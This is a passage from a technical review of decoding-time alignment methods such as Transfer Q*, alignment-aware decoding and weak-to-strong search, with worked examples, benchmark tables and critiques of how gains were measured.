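| 2 | HH-RLHF | Pythia 6.9B with DPO | Pythia 6.9B |
| 3 | Nectar | Starling-7B-α | Mistral 7B |
| 4 | UltraFeedback | Tülu 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
| 5 | UltraFeedback | Zephyr-7B-α | Gemma 7B |
| 6 | UltraFeedback | Zephyr-7B-α | Gemma 2B |

The Transfer Q* experiments used k = 10 and α = 1 throughout because these values gave the most diverse and coherent answers in the first setup. Coherence here is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the answer, so it doesn't measure whether the answer is correct.

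Transfer Q* earned the highest average reward in all six setups. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the researchers rescaled the rewards so that the SFT model scores 0 and Transfer Q* scores 1. They report an improvement of up to 1.45 times over controlled decoding. If that figure uses the same scale, controlled decoding achieved about 69% of Transfer Q*'s gain over the SFT model in that case.

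For the first three setups, GPT-4 rated pairs of answers to 300 prompts for relevance, accuracy and insight on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which Transfer Q* won or tied.

| Transfer Q* compared with | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the SFT model | 86.7 | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| Plain decoding from the baseline | 70.7 | 77.3 | 70.0 |
| ARGS on the baseline | 68.0 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
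| Controlled decoding | 66.7 | 65.3 | 67.3 |

Counting ties as successes makes these figures look stronger than they are. If two equally good methods tied on a third of the prompts, each would win or tie 66.7% of the time. Ratings on a ten-point scale often tie, and GPT-4 called 28% to 36% of the chat comparisons by Xu and colleagues a tie. The last row is therefore compatible with no difference at all between Transfer Q* and controlled decoding. The lead over plain decoding is more convincing, since equal quality would require ties on 40% to 55% of the prompts. With 300 prompts, sampling error adds about five percentage points either way. (All twelve rates are multiples of 1/150, so the comparison may have used only 150 prompts, which would raise the margin to almost eight points.)

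The comparison with controlled decoding has another weakness. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't have its code, so they built an approximate version without the trained network that estimates values. Their result therefore doesn't show how Transfer Q* compares with the full method. Chittepu and colleagues later tested a version of controlled decoding that did train this network. It was the strongest of the token-level methods, ahead of ARGS and PARGS, when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, but their tests didn't include Transfer Q*.

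### Were the baselines what the theory assumes?

The theory of direct transfer assumes that the baseline is optimal for the target reward. In the experiments, however, the target reward came from a separate reward model, while each DPO-tuned baseline had its own implicit reward. Training on similar preferences makes the two rewards related but not equal. The distinction between direct and indirect transfer is also unclear in the experiments, where Zephyr-7B-α with the Gemma 7B reward model appears as both the fifth direct setup and the first realistic test of indirect transfer.

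Starling-7B-α is probably not a DPO-tuned model, although the paper lists it as one. Its developers titled their release *Starling-7B: Improving LLM Helpfulness and Harmlessness with RLAIF*, and RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The method is still valid, because the closed form describes any optimal policy under the KL penalty, whichever algorithm found it. But the third setup isn't evidence about DPO-tuned baselines in particular.

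The first tests of indirect transfer used new target rewards, made by setting part of a reward model's final layer to zero, with two such rewards each for UltraFeedback and Nectar. No DPO-tuned model existed for these altered rewards, so a mismatch was certain. Transfer Q* again earned the highest average reward, and the version without weights did worse. That comparison is the best evidence that the correction helps, though the code may have implemented the weights differently from the equations. Two more realistic tests switched from one trained reward model to another, using Zephyr-7B-α in one and the Pythia model in the other. Transfer Q* had the highest average reward in both, but GPT-4 didn't judge any of the indirect results.

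A few sample answers in the paper's appendix show that decoding for a high reward doesn't guarantee a correct answer. One prompt asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 6, 14, 30, 62, which is 126. Transfer Q* produced the claim that each number is three times the previous one, and ARGS and controlled decoding also got it wrong. Another prompt asks for an output of 1 if an incident breaches protocol and 0 if it doesn't, and Transfer Q* produced a paragraph of explanation with neither digit. These are only examples, but the researchers selected them at random from the test prompts.

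### The cost of rollouts

At each position, Transfer Q* generates ten rollouts that continue to the end of the answer. If every rollout brings the answer to 100 tokens, the first position needs 10 × 99 rollout tokens, the second 10 × 98, and so on, for a total of 49,500. The decoder keeps only the 100 tokens of the answer and discards the rest.

| Method | Tokens generated for a 100-token answer |
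|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 100 |
| Best-of-16 | 1,600 |
| Transfer Q*, rollouts cut off after 20 tokens | 18,000 |
| Transfer Q*, full rollouts | 49,600 |

The reward model must also score 1,000 completions. Running the ten rollouts in parallel saves time, but the decoder can't choose each token until they finish. Decoding therefore takes about 5,000 sequential generation steps, compared with 100 for ordinary sampling. The number of generated tokens grows with the square of the answer's length, so a 1,000-token answer would need about five million.

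With the compute Transfer Q* uses for one 100-token answer, a user could run best-of-N with N = 496. The paper's win rates don't include this demanding comparison. Chakraborty and colleagues do plot best-of-N in their opening figure, where they treat it as the standard for reward, calling it the oracle, and show Transfer Q* narrowing the gap to it.

Cutting rollouts short would save computation, but the reward model would have to score unfinished answers, which is the weakness of ARGS. The paper limits generated answers to 2,048 tokens and mentions no shorter limit for rollouts. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge the added computation and suggest training a small value network, as controlled decoding does, which could learn from the baseline's rollouts once and then estimate values without new ones. But the user would have to train the network for each new reward, which Transfer Q* otherwise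 avoids.

### Rewards with thresholds

Users often care about several qualities at once but may need some of them only to be good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea in SITAlign, a decoder that maximises one reward while keeping the others above set thresholds. The approach is called satisficing, after Herbert Simon's theory that people often settle for an acceptable option instead of searching for the best one.

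A preliminary experiment with Zephyr-7B-β supports using a threshold for harmlessness. The researchers sampled 20 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0 and asked GPT-4 whether they were harmless. GPT-4 rated over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher as harmless, so raising the score further would bring little benefit.

SITAlign estimates each token's value for every reward from rollouts, as Transfer Q* does. It then adds the values, with a weight λ on each secondary reward, and reweights the baseline's probabilities by the total. A secondary reward that already meets its threshold gets a weight of zero. In the following example, the baseline gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, the coefficient on the KL penalty is 1, and the average harmlessness must be at least −12.

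| Token | Helpfulness value | Harmlessness value | Probability without threshold | Probability with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −16 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | −8 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Average harmlessness | | | −13.8 | −12 |

The exact weight on harmlessness is 0.125. Finding it by repeated search at every token would be slow, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation. In this example, such an approximation gives 0.147, slightly more weight than necessary. The threshold applies only to the average, so the decoder still picks token A half of the time, even though that token's expected harmlessness is well below the threshold.

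The researchers compared SITAlign with MOD, a decoder that maximises a weighted combination of rewards. On prompts from a safety dataset, with Zephyr-7B-β as the baseline, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was higher by 22.3%, while its harmlessness met the required level. It also led on the primary reward in a test of helpfulness and humour and in one of summary quality and faithfulness. MOD scored higher on the secondary reward in these tests, but its results depend on its weights, and a different setting might have traded some of that surplus for helpfulness. SITAlign's main advantage is that the user chooses an acceptable level for the secondary reward and the decoder works out the weight.

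SITAlign inherits the problems of the rollouts, including a divergence bound that grows with the length of the answer. Rewards that share a baseline can also share rollouts. The algorithm allows a separate baseline for each reward, but each additional baseline needs its own rollouts.

Decoding toward a single reward can also use several baselines. A token's value under any policy can't exceed Q\*, so if the values are exact, the highest of the baselines' values is at least as close to Q\* as the others. Collab, a 2025 method, draws on this idea by choosing among several aligned models as it generates each token. When the values are estimated from noisy rollouts, taking the highest tends to select estimates that are too high by chance, so adding models could make the estimates too optimistic.

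### A safety limit set in advance

Chittepu and colleagues set the weight λ once, before decoding starts. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), uses one model to score helpfulness r and another to score harmfulness c, and combines the scores as r − λc. To choose λ, a developer samples answers to a small set of prompts and estimates the average harmfulness each value would produce. Average harmfulness never increases as λ rises, so a simple search finds the smallest λ that meets the safety limit. The combined reward works with any decoder, including best-of-N, ARGS and controlled decoding.

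The theory behind this λ describes a policy over whole answers, which multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its combined reward. Best-of-N approximates this policy by choosing among complete answers. A token-level decoder would have to account for every possible continuation to match it, so for these decoders λ is a reasonable setting but doesn't guarantee that the limit holds. Even for whole answers, the limit applies to the average over prompts, and it may fail if real prompts differ from the calibration set.

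The LARA experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B after supervised fine-tuning, not DPO-tuned baselines. With best-of-N and the calibrated λ, average harmfulness met the limit. Smaller values of λ led to harmfulness above the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. On 1,024 test prompts with the Llama model, best-of-N had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods. The scoring models rated it more helpful than SafeDPO, a version of DPO with a safety constraint, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which trains the model by reinforcement learning under a similar constraint, did better than any of the decoding methods.

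All the token-level methods made the Llama model less helpful than it was before steering, according to the same scoring models. GPT-4o-mini rated controlled decoding more favourably, but its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, so its ratings may have reflected general quality. Transfer Q* might have done better than the token-level methods in this test because it scores complete rollouts, which a DPO-tuned baseline would write. It would still have to beat best-of-N, which also scores complete answers and needs far fewer of them.

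## How can the gap between a DPO model and its reference steer decoding?

A DPO-tuned model and its SFT model can steer decoding without a separate reward model, because the log-ratio between them scores every token. Some methods weight this score more or less heavily than training did, and others pick the token with the highest score. The score can also guide a larger model or be combined with the scores of other tuned models. Most of these methods need much less computation than Transfer Q\*, but they can steer only toward preferences that a tuned model has learned.

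### Changing β after training

Developers normally look for a good β by training several models with different values. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, imitate those models with just two checkpoints. In the closed form for the optimal policy, replacing β with β/λ gives

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big(e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)^{\lambda}.$$

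By the same closed form, e^(r/β) equals the tuned model's probability divided by the reference model's, apart from a factor that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this removes the reward:

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The factor λ multiplies every log-ratio. The table continues the example in which the reference model gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, B's reward is higher by 1, and training used β = 1.

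| λ | Equivalent β | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | Infinite | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 (DPO-tuned model) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

At λ = 2, the better answer becomes the more likely one without further training. Extrapolating the weights with α = 1 also gave 0.65, but only for a model whose log-odds are linear in its weights. Mixing the two models' probabilities doesn't require this linearity.

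Applying the formula to whole answers would again require a sum over every possible answer, so Liu and colleagues apply it to one token at a time. A language model gives each token a raw score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If h_DPO and h_SFT are the two models' logits, the decoder samples the next token from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda\, h_{\mathrm{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big).$$

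### Why rescaling each token is only approximate

Retraining with a smaller β changes how the model would finish an answer, which changes the value of the answer's first token. Rescaling does not account for this effect. In the film example, an ideal DPO-tuned model with β = 1 gives "Not" a probability of 0.68. The table compares the rescaled version of that model with ideal models trained at β/λ.

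| λ | β/λ | P("Not") after retraining | P("Not") after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The best continuation of "Not" is "bad", with a reward of 6. The SFT model gives "bad" a probability of only 0.45 after "Not", so always choosing it incurs a KL penalty of about 0.8β. This makes the value of "Not" about 5.2 when β = 1 and 5.6 when β = 0.5. A model retrained at β = 0.5 would use the higher value, but rescaling uses the log-ratio from the original training at β = 1, which reflects the lower one. Rescaling gives exact probabilities only for the last token, given the tokens before it, because nothing comes after it.

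### How closely rescaling matches retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by retraining models at the values of β that λ was meant to simulate. In the simplest test, T5-small summarised news articles and earned the full reward for any summary with a length from 40 to 50. The rescaled and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. Both wrote worse summaries as the length reward rose, because length was a poor proxy for quality.

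They then trained the larger T5-Large on Reddit summaries by reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 and varied λ from 0.5 to 10. Google's PaLM 2 judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. Rescaled and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both improved on the original when the penalty was weaker. Rescaling matched retraining less closely, and the gap widened as λ grew, when models were measured by how often they gave the human-preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

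When they trained T5-Large with DPO instead, a λ below 1 worked better, so that model had moved too far from its reference. Zephyr turned out to have a similar problem, although chat scores alone didn't reveal it. Its MT-Bench score was close to its highest at λ = 1, but it was nearly as high at λ = 0.5. Liu and colleagues therefore retrained Zephyr with β = 0.2, the value that λ = 0.5 imitates:

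| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr's SFT model | 36.5 | 43.6 | 59.8 |
| Zephyr, β = 0.1 | 12.7 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 30.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |

DPO with β = 0.1 had reduced Zephyr's accuracy in school mathematics by about two thirds. Retraining with β = 0.2 recovered most of the loss and lowered the MT-Bench score only from 7.37 to 7.23. Because these results come from the retrained model, they show that rescaling can find a promising β, but not that the rescaled model would have scored as well.

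Very large values of λ damage the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but some of its words ran together. In another test, PaLM 2 had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. Raising λ to 2 removed invented claims, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters. These are single examples, but they fit the decline in quality that other researchers found as models moved away from their reference.

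Rescaling takes twice the memory and computation of ordinary decoding, because both models must run for every token. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this, but the averaged Zephyr models did worse on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest finding a good λ by rescaling and then training one model at the corresponding β.

### Building the control into one model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, reduce the memory needed by putting both models in one network. They take an SFT model and insert a copy of its first layer before the original layers, with some of the copy's weights set to zero so that it initially passes its input through unchanged. DPO then trains only this new layer. During decoding, the network runs once with the new layer and once without it, and the decoder mixes the two sets of logits with weight λ. This method stores only one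 extra layer but still takes two passes per token.

At λ = 1, the method performed about as well as ordinary DPO in most chat tests. The table shows how λ affected a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Arena-Hard measures the win rate on difficult user requests, with another Qwen model as the judge.

| λ | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 7.01 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 7.53 | 77.8 |
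| 1 | 45.1 | 6.70 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 5.94 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 5.58 | 65.5 |

Raising λ improved single replies up to λ = 1.5, but follow-up replies got worse from λ = 1 onward and mathematics got worse throughout. Ordinary DPO scored 7.80 on the second turn, so this model lost some of its ability to hold a conversation even at λ = 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K accuracy rose from 57.0% to 60.7% at λ = 1, then fell to 54.7% at λ = 2. No single λ is best for every task. This is a reason to let users adjust it, but choosing it by chat quality alone is risky.

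### Choosing the token with the highest log-ratio

As λ grows, the log-ratio matters more relative to the SFT model's own probabilities. Alignment-aware decoding (AAD) is the limiting case, in which tokens are ranked by their log-ratios alone. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues designed it in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2026) to correct for the biases that the optimal policy keeps from the SFT model. In the 0.8/0.2 example, greedy decoding from the DPO-tuned model picks A, while AAD picks B, which has the higher log-ratio and reward.

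Ranking every token in the vocabulary this way would produce nonsense, because the log-ratio is unreliable for very rare tokens. AAD therefore considers only tokens that the DPO-tuned model finds plausible:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{V}_\alpha}\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a \mid s)}, \qquad \mathcal{V}_\alpha = \Big\{a : \pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(a \mid s) \ge \alpha \max_{a'} \pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(a' \mid s)\Big\}.$$

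Here s is the text so far and α is a threshold, which Berdoz and colleagues set to 0.1. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar. With these invented probabilities for the first token, the cut-off is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045:

| Token | SFT model | DPO-tuned model | Log-ratio | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.11 | Yes |
| No | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.34 | Yes |
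| Maybe | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.63 | Yes |
| % | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | No |

Greedy decoding picks "Yes", AAD picks "No", and AAD without the filter would pick the percent sign. The filter also keeps AAD from replacing predictable words. If the DPO-tuned model gives the second half of a name a probability of 0.99, no other token can pass.

Even with perfect log-ratios, AAD may miss the answer with the highest reward. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 5, while another leads to a reward of 6 with probability 0.1 under the SFT model and 0 otherwise. With β = 1, the second token's value is only about 3.7, because it subtracts the KL penalty for choosing an unlikely continuation. AAD therefore takes the first token, although a decoder without the penalty could get 6.

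### What alignment-aware decoding gains

Berdoz and colleagues trained DPO models on a tenth of the training data from each of six preference datasets, to imitate a shortage of labels. Reward models trained on much more data scored the answers. Best-of-2 chose between its two samples with a weaker reward model trained on the same tenth as the DPO-tuned model. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two of the datasets:

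| Decoding method | UltraFeedback reward | AAD's win rate | HH-RLHF reward | AAD's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, SFT model | 0.58 | 86% | −1.89 | 62% |
| Greedy, DPO-tuned model | 0.68 | 86% | −1.83 | 61% |
| Best-of-2 | 0.85 | 85% | −1.65 | 64% |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 1.04 | 83% | −1.74 | 61% |
| AAD | 2.21 | – | −0.97 | – |

Emulated fine-tuning adds a multiple of the log-ratio to a base model's log-probabilities. In this experiment, the base was the SFT model, so the calculation is the same as decoding-time realignment, apparently with λ = 4. The comparison tests whether it's better to rank by the log-ratio alone or to keep some weight on the SFT model's probabilities.

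Rewards can't be compared directly across datasets because their scales differ, but AAD's win rates were much lower on HH-RLHF, between 57% and 65% for all four models in the main experiment. Noisy labels may be one reason, since the reward model trained on the full HH-RLHF training set correctly predicted only 70% of held-out labels, compared with 76% for UltraFeedback.

DPO training that updated small adapters instead of all the weights raised the model's greedy-decoding reward on UltraFeedback only from 0.58 to 0.68. Training all the weights raised it to 1.04 but reduced AAD's reward from 2.21 to 1.59. The same model showed a similar drop on five of the six datasets. A DPO-tuned model that gives better answers by itself is therefore not always a better guide for decoding. On HH-RLHF, the fully trained 3-billion-parameter model did better with emulated fine-tuning, which beat AAD in 65%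 of comparisons.

Berdoz and colleagues applied AAD to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, whose SFT and DPO checkpoints are both public. Using public checkpoints makes this test closer to how people reuse DPO-tuned models. The table gives the share of AlpacaEval comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred AAD's answer.

| AAD compared with | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, DPO-tuned model | 71.5% | 75.2% |
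| Best-of-2 | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 58.1% | 55.8% |

AAD's lead over emulated fine-tuning is the smallest, so much of its advantage over greedy decoding probably comes from amplifying the log-ratio, which both methods do. Answer length may also contribute, because language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. In one sample from the paper, the task is to give a thermostat's product category. Greedy decoding gives the label "Smart Home", while AAD gives a full sentence with an explanation.

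Forty people also compared answers from a 3-billion-parameter model. They preferred AAD to greedy DPO decoding 58.7% of the time and to best-of-2 73.5% of the time. If they divided their 502 judgements evenly among the ten possible pairs of methods, each percentage comes from about 50 judgements, too few to distinguish 58.7% from 50%. They ranked greedy DPO decoding above best-of-2 and emulated fine-tuning, while the reward model ranked it below both.

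### What the log-ratio must come from

AAD depends on having the right reference model. Berdoz and colleagues replaced the SFT model with smaller Llama chat models, as in contrastive decoding, an earlier method that favours tokens that are more probable under a strong model than under a weak one. On the Skywork preference dataset, the reward fell from 19.3 to 13.1 with a 1-billion-parameter reference and to 10.9 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Both scores are below the 13.6 from greedy decoding with the DPO-tuned model, so a plausible substitute for the SFT checkpoint can remove the whole benefit of AAD.

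AAD also gave mixed results with PPO-trained models. It earned the highest reward on two datasets, but on Skywork it scored 3.0, compared with 7.2 for greedy decoding and 10.4 for best-of-2. Berdoz and colleagues explain that PPO optimises the policy directly and doesn't preserve the gap that AAD exploits. But in theory PPO and DPO aim for the same policy, so a PPO-trained model's log-ratio should mean the same thing as a DPO-trained model's. Emulated fine-tuning also scored only 3.5 on Skywork, which suggests that the PPO-trained model's log-ratio was a poor signal for choosing tokens and that AAD's way of using it was not the main problem.

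Searching harder for a high log-ratio can also lower answer quality. The researchers combined AAD with beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and extends the best ones. On Skywork, quality fell rapidly as the number of partial answers grew. Quality improved only when they stopped using the log-ratio at predictable tokens, where a small difference between the models can override an obvious continuation.

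On a single GPU, AAD runs at roughly half the speed of greedy decoding. A developer can avoid this slowdown by using AAD to generate training data. Berdoz and colleagues paired AAD's answers, marked as preferred, with ordinary samples from the DPO-tuned model and trained on these pairs with DPO. On UltraFeedback, the best model after one round beat the original in 62% of comparisons under greedy decoding. A second round brought the win rate back to 50%, so the gain didn't accumulate.

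### Steering a larger model with a small pair

The log-ratio doesn't have to guide the model it came from. If a small DPO-tuned model and its SFT model express a reward, the closed form also gives the optimal policy for a larger model under the same reward and β:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{large}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{large}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small\,DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{small\,SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

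Suppose the pair from the 0.8/0.2 example guides a larger model that gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. Multiplying these by the small pair's ratios, 0.595/0.8 = 0.74 for A and 0.405/0.2 = 2.02 for B, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives B a new probability of 0.64. Training the larger model to the optimum for the same reward would give exactly this result.

Emulated fine-tuning and the closely related proxy tuning apply the formula one token at a time, adding the small pair's log-ratio, often multiplied by a weight, to the larger model's log-probability. According to Liu and colleagues, emulated fine-tuning began as a tool for studying what pretraining and fine-tuning contribute at different model sizes, and proxy tuning later proved competitive with ordinary fine-tuning on various benchmarks. Both methods have the same token-level error as decoding-time realignment.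 They also require all three models to share a vocabulary, because the decoder adds their scores token by token.

### Ranking chunks of text

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, remove the vocabulary constraint by letting the large model write short chunks of text and using the small pair only to rank them. The ranking uses the summed log-ratio of the answer so far, which estimates how well an unfinished answer can still turn out. With W partial answers, K continuations of each and L tokens per chunk, the search works as follows:

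```
beams = W copies of the prompt

repeat until every beam is a finished answer:
    candidates = []
    for each beam:
        the large model samples K continuations of L tokens
        add each (beam + continuation) to candidates
    for each candidate:
        score = logprob(small DPO model, answer so far)
                - logprob(small SFT model, answer so far)
    beams = the W candidates with the highest scores

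return the beam with the highest score
```

If the models have different vocabularies, the software converts each candidate to plain text and splits it into the small models' tokens before scoring. The search doesn't need the large model's probabilities, so it works even with a model available only through an API. Sampling every chunk from the large model limits how far the result can drift from that model's usual output. When W = 1 and a chunk is a whole answer, the method becomes best-of-N with the implicit reward as the scorer.

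In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-β and its SFT model to guide five chat models on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. Best-of-N used the same implicit reward and the same number of samples as the search.

| Guided model | No guidance | Emulated fine-tuning | Best-of-N | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
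| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2% | 15.5% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | Different vocabulary | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | Different vocabulary | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | No access to probabilities | 19.6% | 20.1% |

Zephyr's win rate was 13.2%, yet it improved models much better than itself. These systems are now several generations old, so the search's 2024 results don't predict its effect on a current model.

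Best-of-N accounts for much of the improvement. It produced 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained by Llama 3 70B and 3.6 of the 4.1 gained by GPT-3.5. With 805 prompts, sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the search's smaller leads over best-of-N could be chance. But the search led in all five comparisons above and in five more with Tülu 2 7B as the guide.

The Tülu experiment also shows that the quality of a guide's own answers is a poor indicator of how useful its log-ratio is. The DPO-tuned Tülu model won 9.5% of comparisons, only slightly more than its SFT model, which won 9.0%. Yet together they raised Llama 3 70B's win rate from 34.4% to 39.1%, a larger gain than Zephyr produced.

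In simpler tests, Zhou and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with DPO and used it to guide models with up to 8 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, the search beat the other decoding methods and nearly matched training the large models directly. On positive film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search wherever the models' vocabularies matched, but only when the weight on the log-ratio was tuned to 4 instead of the 1 given by the derivation. Changing a review's sentiment may take only a few different words, which token-level changes can supply, whereas a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

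### Searching a tree of continuations

Weak-to-strong search can't return to a partial answer it has dropped. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps every partial answer in a tree, using a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Each round selects a promising partial answer, and the large model extends it with several new chunks. The small pair's log-ratio scores each chunk. If a chunk scores well, the search passes its score back to the text that led to it, which makes that text more likely to be selected again.

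Ding and colleagues changed the usual search in two ways. Game programs normally average the results below each branch because an opponent can block the best line. A decoder has no opponent, so W2S-AlignTree keeps the highest score instead. It also explores more where the large model is uncertain about the next token. When the search ends, the small pair scores the complete answers on the most promising branches, and the decoder returns the best one. (The paper prints this final score as one log-probability divided by the other, although its description matches the log-ratio.)

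The tree search, guided by DPO-tuned GPT-2, raised the sentiment score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 4.79, compared with 4.36 for weak-to-strong search. The instruction-following test used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and its base model instead of DPO and SFT checkpoints, so the log-ratio also reflects SFT.

Two reward models scored eight large models in this test, for 16 comparisons. W2S-AlignTree had the highest score in 12, and weak-to-strong search had the highest in the other four, all with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama 3 8B Instruct. Those two models were among the highest scoring without guidance. The extra search seems most useful for models that haven't learned to follow instructions, and some of that gain may come simply from teaching them the chat format. Because all the scores came from reward models, the test doesn't show whether people would notice the improvements.

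### Mixing models trained for different objectives

If developers have trained separate DPO models for several rewards, a decoder can combine their log-ratios. Suppose each model i started from the same SFT model with the same β and is optimal for its reward r_i. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues derive the optimal policy for the combined reward Σλ_i r_i:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)^{\,1-\sum_i \lambda_i}\; \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\lambda_i}.$$

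When the weights λ_i add up to 1, the SFT model cancels out and the decoder needs only the tuned models. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), the 2024 method compared with SITAlign in the tests described earlier, uses this kind of mixture. The user can change the weights for each request without further training.

The mixture can favour a compromise that none of the models would choose. In this example, the SFT model gives each answer a probability of 1/3, β = 1, and both weights are 0.5.

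| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Safety reward | Helpfulness model | Safety model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Refusal | 0 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Useful answer without those details | 2 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

This works because the mixture multiplies probabilities, so an answer needs a reasonable probability under both models. Choosing at random between the two models would give the compromise a probability of only 0.26.

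The result is less certain when the decoder mixes the models one token at a time. Each model's log-ratio reflects the value of a token if that model generates the rest of the answer. The helpfulness model may favour "Sure" because it would go on to give the dangerous details, although the mixture might not. Equal weights also won't give the two objectives equal influence if one model's log-ratios are larger because of differences in β or training length.

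Models from different developers often start from different SFT models too. The simple formula then fails, and each log-ratio needs its own reference. For example, Zephyr and Tülu 2 7B share a tokenizer but not an SFT model, so adding their log-ratios requires four checkpoints.

### What each method requires

The table counts passes for each token of the final answer. A pass through a small model takes much less compute than one through a large model, and software can run many of the passes in parallel.

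| Method | Models needed | Passes per token | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding-time realignment | DPO-tuned model and its SFT model | 2 | Shared |
| Alignment control in one model | One model with an added layer | 2 | Shared |
| Alignment-aware decoding | DPO-tuned model and its SFT model | 2 | Shared |
| Emulated fine-tuning, proxy tuning | Large model and small tuned pair | 1 large, 2 small | Must be shared |
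| Weak-to-strong search, W = K = 2 | Large model and small tuned pair | 4 large, 8 small | Can differ; large model's probabilities not needed |
| W2S-AlignTree | Large model and small tuned pair | Depends on the number of search rounds | Can differ; large model's probabilities needed |
| Mixing n objectives | n tuned models, plus the SFT model unless the weights add up to 1 | n or n + 1 | Must be shared |

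## When does decoding from a DPO baseline help, and how should the gains be judged?

Decoding helps when the reward model scores the candidate answers accurately and the baseline model gives good answers a reasonable probability. Searching harder with an imperfect reward model eventually makes answers worse even while their reward scores keep rising, so a higher score is weak evidence of improvement. A reported gain should hold against best-of-N with the same compute, under a different judge, on preference data that the models don't share, and with a stronger baseline.

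### Why selecting harder can lower quality

As N grows, best-of-N samples rarer answers, and some of these score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Suppose a baseline model writes three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Probability | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 0.10 | 9 | 9 |
| Flawed but convincing | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |

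The reward model is exactly right about 99% of the baseline's answers, but a large enough N will find the other 1%.

| N | Chance of returning a flawed answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
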